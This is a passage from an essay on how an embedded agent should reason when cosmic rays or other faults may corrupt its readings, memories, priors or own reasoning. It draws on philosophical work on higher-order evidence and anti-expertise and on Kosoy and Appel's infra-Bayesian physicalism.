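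She doesn't need to know the error rate in advance either. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and she can look inside the envelopes afterwards. If nine of the first ten readings are correct, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. But she learns this by comparing the camera's readings with what she sees in the envelopes. If whatever corrupts the camera also corrupts her view of the opened envelope in the same way, the two will always agree, and she learns nothing from their agreement.

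The prior can also cause trouble. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider an agent like AIXI when someone throws a towel over its camera. Such an agent describes the world in terms of its own observations and favours simple descriptions. "Every pixel is black" is a very simple event in those terms, so supposing that the laws of physics change whenever it happens adds little complexity. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing about one camera is special. The agent can represent the hypothesis that its sensor is covered or broken, but its prior also gives a good deal of weight to the absurd one.

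### A memory or a prior that may be false

Much the same method works for memory, which is a reading of the past. Suppose Eve puts her chance of deciding on the $100 at one in a million. She then finds the $100 in her hand, which raises the probability of a ray to one half. But she remembers deciding to take it, and her memory of her own decisions is wrong one time in a thousand. She would have this memory with probability 0.999 if no ray struck, and 0.001 if one did. The memory therefore lowers the probability of a ray from one half to one in a thousand.

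This assumes that memory errors are independent of rays. If half the rays that reverse a decision also rewrite the memory to match, the chance of a ray is about one in three. If all of them do, her memory is no evidence either way and the chance stays at one half. She can do these calculations if she knows how the faults are related.

A false memory can also put an agent in the trap in the first place. Suppose an agent stores the number of times it has decided on the $1 as a binary count, and the count stands at 44,464. By Laplace's rule, its chance of deciding on the $100 next time is about one in 44,000, which is well above the threshold. One flipped bit, like the one that gave the Schaerbeek candidate extra votes, can add 65,536 to the count and make it 110,000. The chance then falls to about one in 110,000, which puts the agent just inside the trap even though it never made the extra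 decisions.

EDT would avoid this trap if Eve doubted her record enough. Suppose the record, if accurate, makes it certain that she will decide on the $1, but she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is corrupt and that she is equally likely to decide on either sum. Her probability q of deciding on the $100 is then 0.0005, about 55 times the threshold, and EDT values taking the $100 at about $98. If she thinks corrupt records are as rare as rays, q is only half a millionth, which is below the threshold, and she still takes the $1. She therefore needs independent grounds for thinking that her memory fails more often than her hand fails to carry out her decisions.

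A corrupted prior is harder to deal with, because a prior isn't a record of anything. Eve could still treat it as the product of some earlier process and ask how likely it is that a ray has altered it. But to answer, she needs another prior about where her priors come from, and she stores that one in the same circuits.

The harm depends on the size of the alteration. Suppose a ray cuts the weight of the true hypothesis from one half to one in a million. If each observation favours that hypothesis over its rivals by two to one, twenty observations will restore it. If the ray cuts the weight to zero, no amount of evidence will restore it, because conditioning only rescales existing weights. Demski and Garrabrant point out in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* that a Bayesian whose prior omits the truth still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in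 that prior. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may not match how often things happen.

An embedded agent can't avoid this by listing every possible fault in advance. It would have to model every detail of its environment, including itself, and, as Demski and Garrabrant say, an agent can't fit inside its own head.

### Evidence that one's own reasoning has failed

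Finally, suppose the ray strikes the circuits that carry out the updating. Ordinary Bayesian theory cannot represent this case, because it gives every logical truth a probability of one, including the correct result of an update from given inputs.

An engineer would run the update three times and take a majority vote. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the vote will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. This is good practice, but a particle can also strike whatever counts the votes.

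Philosophers have studied the human version of this problem as *higher-order evidence*. David Christensen, in an interview with 3:16, describes it as evidence that bears on a claim by bearing on the reliability of one's thinking about it. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* gives two standard examples. In the first, from Adam Elga, a pilot works out that he has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then remembers that he is suffering from hypoxia. This shortage of oxygen often impairs pilots' reasoning without their noticing, so that they reach the right conclusion only half the time. In the second, from Christensen, someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug with a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* adds more ordinary sources, such as bias, fatigue and disagreement with someone equally well informed.

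This kind of evidence fits badly with conditioning. Hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel the plane has. If the gauge and the distance imply that the pilot has enough, they imply it whether or not he is short of oxygen, so the news about hypoxia doesn't change the probability of enough fuel given the gauge. By the rules of conditioning he should carry on to Hawaii, which seems reckless.

Calibrationists say that his confidence should match how reliable he would expect his reasoning to be, judged independently of that reasoning. On this view, he should be 50 per cent confident, or 80 per cent if hypoxic pilots were right four times in five. He would treat his own conclusion as Eve treated the camera's reading, asking how often someone in his condition is right after concluding that the fuel is enough, rather than what the gauge implies.

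Schoenfield (2022) doubts that considerations of truth or accuracy can tell a person when to set his reasoning aside. Suppose his reasoning makes him 95 per cent confident, and he measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between his confidence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If he relies on his reasoning, he expects an inaccuracy of 0.0475 from staying at 95 per cent and 0.25 from dropping to 50. If he sets it aside, he expects 0.4525 from staying and 0.25 from dropping. Either way, the calculation supports the choice he has already made about whether to rely on his reasoning. He also can't adopt a policy of always setting doubtful reasoning aside, because he could doubt any of his faculties and would end up believing nothing. Schoenfield concludes that those who want him to abandon the belief cannot justify this without also becoming sceptics about everything.

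Christensen thinks that even an ideally rational agent should become less confident of a logical truth on learning that its reasoning may be faulty. Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, is inclined to agree about ordinary people but not about ideal agents. If ideal agents are Bayesian, Schwarz must be right about them, because they give logical truths a probability of one, and conditioning cannot lower it. So an agent that can doubt its own logic is not an ideal Bayesian.

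Another response is to accept that norms can conflict. The encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that one norm requires the pilot to believe his conclusion and another requires him to suspend judgment. Christensen has compared two models of higher-order evidence and finds that the more promising one bears on whether *epistemic akrasia*, believing something while thinking that some other belief would be more rational, can itself be rational. This state may be tolerable when no action depends on the belief, but the pilot still has to decide whether to turn round.

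### Why nobody can think themselves reliably wrong

Doubting one's own judgment, unlike doubting someone else's, seems to threaten incoherence, because one has to use the judgment to condemn it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Self-Doubt*). Egan and Elga's *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005) distinguishes an *unreliable* faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an *anti-reliable* one, which tends to get things positively wrong. Hypoxic pilots who are right half the time are unreliable. An *anti-expert* on some claim believes it if it is false and doesn't believe it if it is true.

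The argument is simplest for a single claim, M. Eve counts as believing M if her confidence in it is at least one half, and A is the proposition that she is an anti-expert about M. We assume that her probabilities are consistent and that she knows what she believes.

1. Suppose her confidence in M is at least one half. She knows that she believes M, so in her view she is an anti-expert exactly if M is false. Her confidence in A is therefore 1 − P(M), which is at most one half.
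2. Suppose instead that her confidence in M is below one half. She knows that she doesn't believe M, so in her view she is an anti-expert exactly if M is true. Her confidence in A is therefore P(M), which is below one half.
3. Her confidence in M must be one or the other, so P(A) is never more than one half.

The result is surprising because the argument doesn't use the evidence for A. Philosophers often give the example of a neurologist who has studied a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. She has seen it work on hundreds of patients and is now wearing it herself. Everyone else in the room can be 99 per cent sure that she is an anti-expert about her own brain, but she can't be more than 50 per cent sure unless she becomes inconsistent or loses track of what she believes.

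The neurologist can't escape by reversing her opinion, because the reversed opinion would be her new opinion and the device would apply to that as well. Whichever way she leans on whether her brain is in the state, her leaning is evidence for the opposite. Eve could reverse the reading of the camera that erred nine times in ten because her view of which envelope to open was separate from the reading.

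The same contrast separates the original cosmic ray from one that corrupts judgment. An agent can coherently believe that rays reverse nine in ten of its decisions, and it can profit from that belief by deciding on the $1 to get the $100. It can't coherently believe that rays have reversed nine in ten of its present, all-things-considered opinions, though it can believe this about the opinions it held last week or about another machine of the same model.

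The result depends on how well Eve knows her own beliefs. If she is only 90 per cent sure what they are, the limit on her confidence in A rises to 60 per cent. Egan and Elga take their argument to show that considering oneself an anti-expert is never reasonable. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that it can be reasonable for agents like us, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by considering themselves anti-experts. Both views can be right about different agents, since the proof rules out the belief for someone who is already consistent, but a person who is inconsistent anyway may do better with a true belief that conflicts with their other beliefs.

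### Programs that the physical world runs

The theorems in Appel's post on the cosmic ray assume an agent that never dies and never misremembers, and Appel leaves removing that assumption to later work. Some of the post's hypotheses describe the world from outside, with the agent as one part of it. Others take the agent's policy as an input and predict what the agent will see. Appel asks how to derive such predictions from an outside description in which the agent can die or the boundary between agent and world can otherwise fail, but treats the question as out of scope.

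Infra-Bayesian physicalism partly does this. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own source code. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe runs. Kosoy explains the test in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If the physical world would certainly look different depending on whether a program outputs 0 or 1, the universe is running that program. If the world would look the same, there is no reason to think the universe is running it.

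The agent locates itself in the same way, by asking whether its choice of which hand to raise on seeing a red room would change the world. If it would, the universe is running the agent's program with a red room as input, and the agent should expect to see one.

The test requires the agent to be uncertain about the outputs without assigning them probabilities. According to Kosoy, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis makes nearly every program seem to be always running, because a reasoner who already knows what 2 + 2 equals will find the answer "in" any universe.

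For a program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel prove that

greatest probability that the universe doesn't run the program = 1 − d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two outputs would give to any physical event. Suppose a machine displays the program's output, and a cosmic ray flips the display with probability ε. The display shows a 1 with probability 1 − ε if the output is 1, and with probability ε if it is 0, so d is 1 − 2ε. At a ray probability of one in a million, there are at most two chances in a million that the universe isn't running the program. The theory therefore tolerates occasional faults, and they make a program slightly less present in the world.

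But the theory has no category for a program that runs *wrongly*. If rays flipped the display nine times in ten, d would be 0.8, the same as if they flipped it once in ten. As with the envelopes, what matters is how much the display reveals about the output, and it reveals the same amount in both cases. A ray can't change a program's output, which is a mathematical fact, but it can change how closely a particular machine follows that output.

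Redundant circuits make d larger by making errors rarer, but they don't give the agent extra copies of itself. Kosoy asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against cosmic rays, contains one copy of the program or two. She thinks the question has no answer, and it makes no difference in her theory.

### Memories for which the agent does not answer

The theory deals with false memories by limiting what the agent decides. To evaluate a policy, the agent imagines that its program's outputs follow that policy, but only for histories that meet two conditions. The universe must have run the program at every earlier step, with outputs that match the recorded actions, and the external computer the agent uses for experiments must have given correct results. If someone simulates the agent waking up with invented memories, the agent treats whatever the simulation does as part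 of the outside world. Kosoy argues that an agent that had to decide what to do in such cases could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn anything.

If Eve's record lists the acts she performed, one ray can stop everything she does afterward from counting as her decision. Suppose her program outputs "take the $1", but a ray makes her hand take the $100. The record now contains an act her program didn't choose, so the history fails the first condition. If the record instead lists her decisions and stores what her hand did as an observation, the history passes, and the ray is something that happened to her. The theory therefore handles a ray that strikes after the decision only if the agent's "action" is its decision.

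The conditions also don't help an agent detect a false memory. The agent with the flipped bit in its count can't tell that its history fails the test, so it will still act on the count of 110,000. The theory only excludes that act from the evaluation. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative and haven't yet proved that agents that use it learn well.

Unlike Appel's post, the theory includes death. An agent dies when the universe stops running its program on further inputs. But under the theory's mathematics, an agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal that it is. An agent that assumes the worst therefore can't usefully want fewer programs to run. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death has to be the worst possible outcome, and Kosoy says that every way she knows of avoiding such results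 means accepting something philosophically strange.

A corrupted updating procedure remains outside the theory. Kosoy and Appel score source code by how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well. A badly written reasoner gets a low score, but the score depends on what the code would output, not on what a damaged machine does with it. The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, which helps with faults that occur later. A pilot who decides before take-off to land at the nearest airport if anyone reports hypoxia won't need to calculate his fuel while short of oxygen, but he does need to have been thinking clearly when he decided. Similarly, a physicalist agent has to calculate the bridge transform and the expected loss of each policy correctly, and none of its hypotheses allows for a mistake in that calculation.
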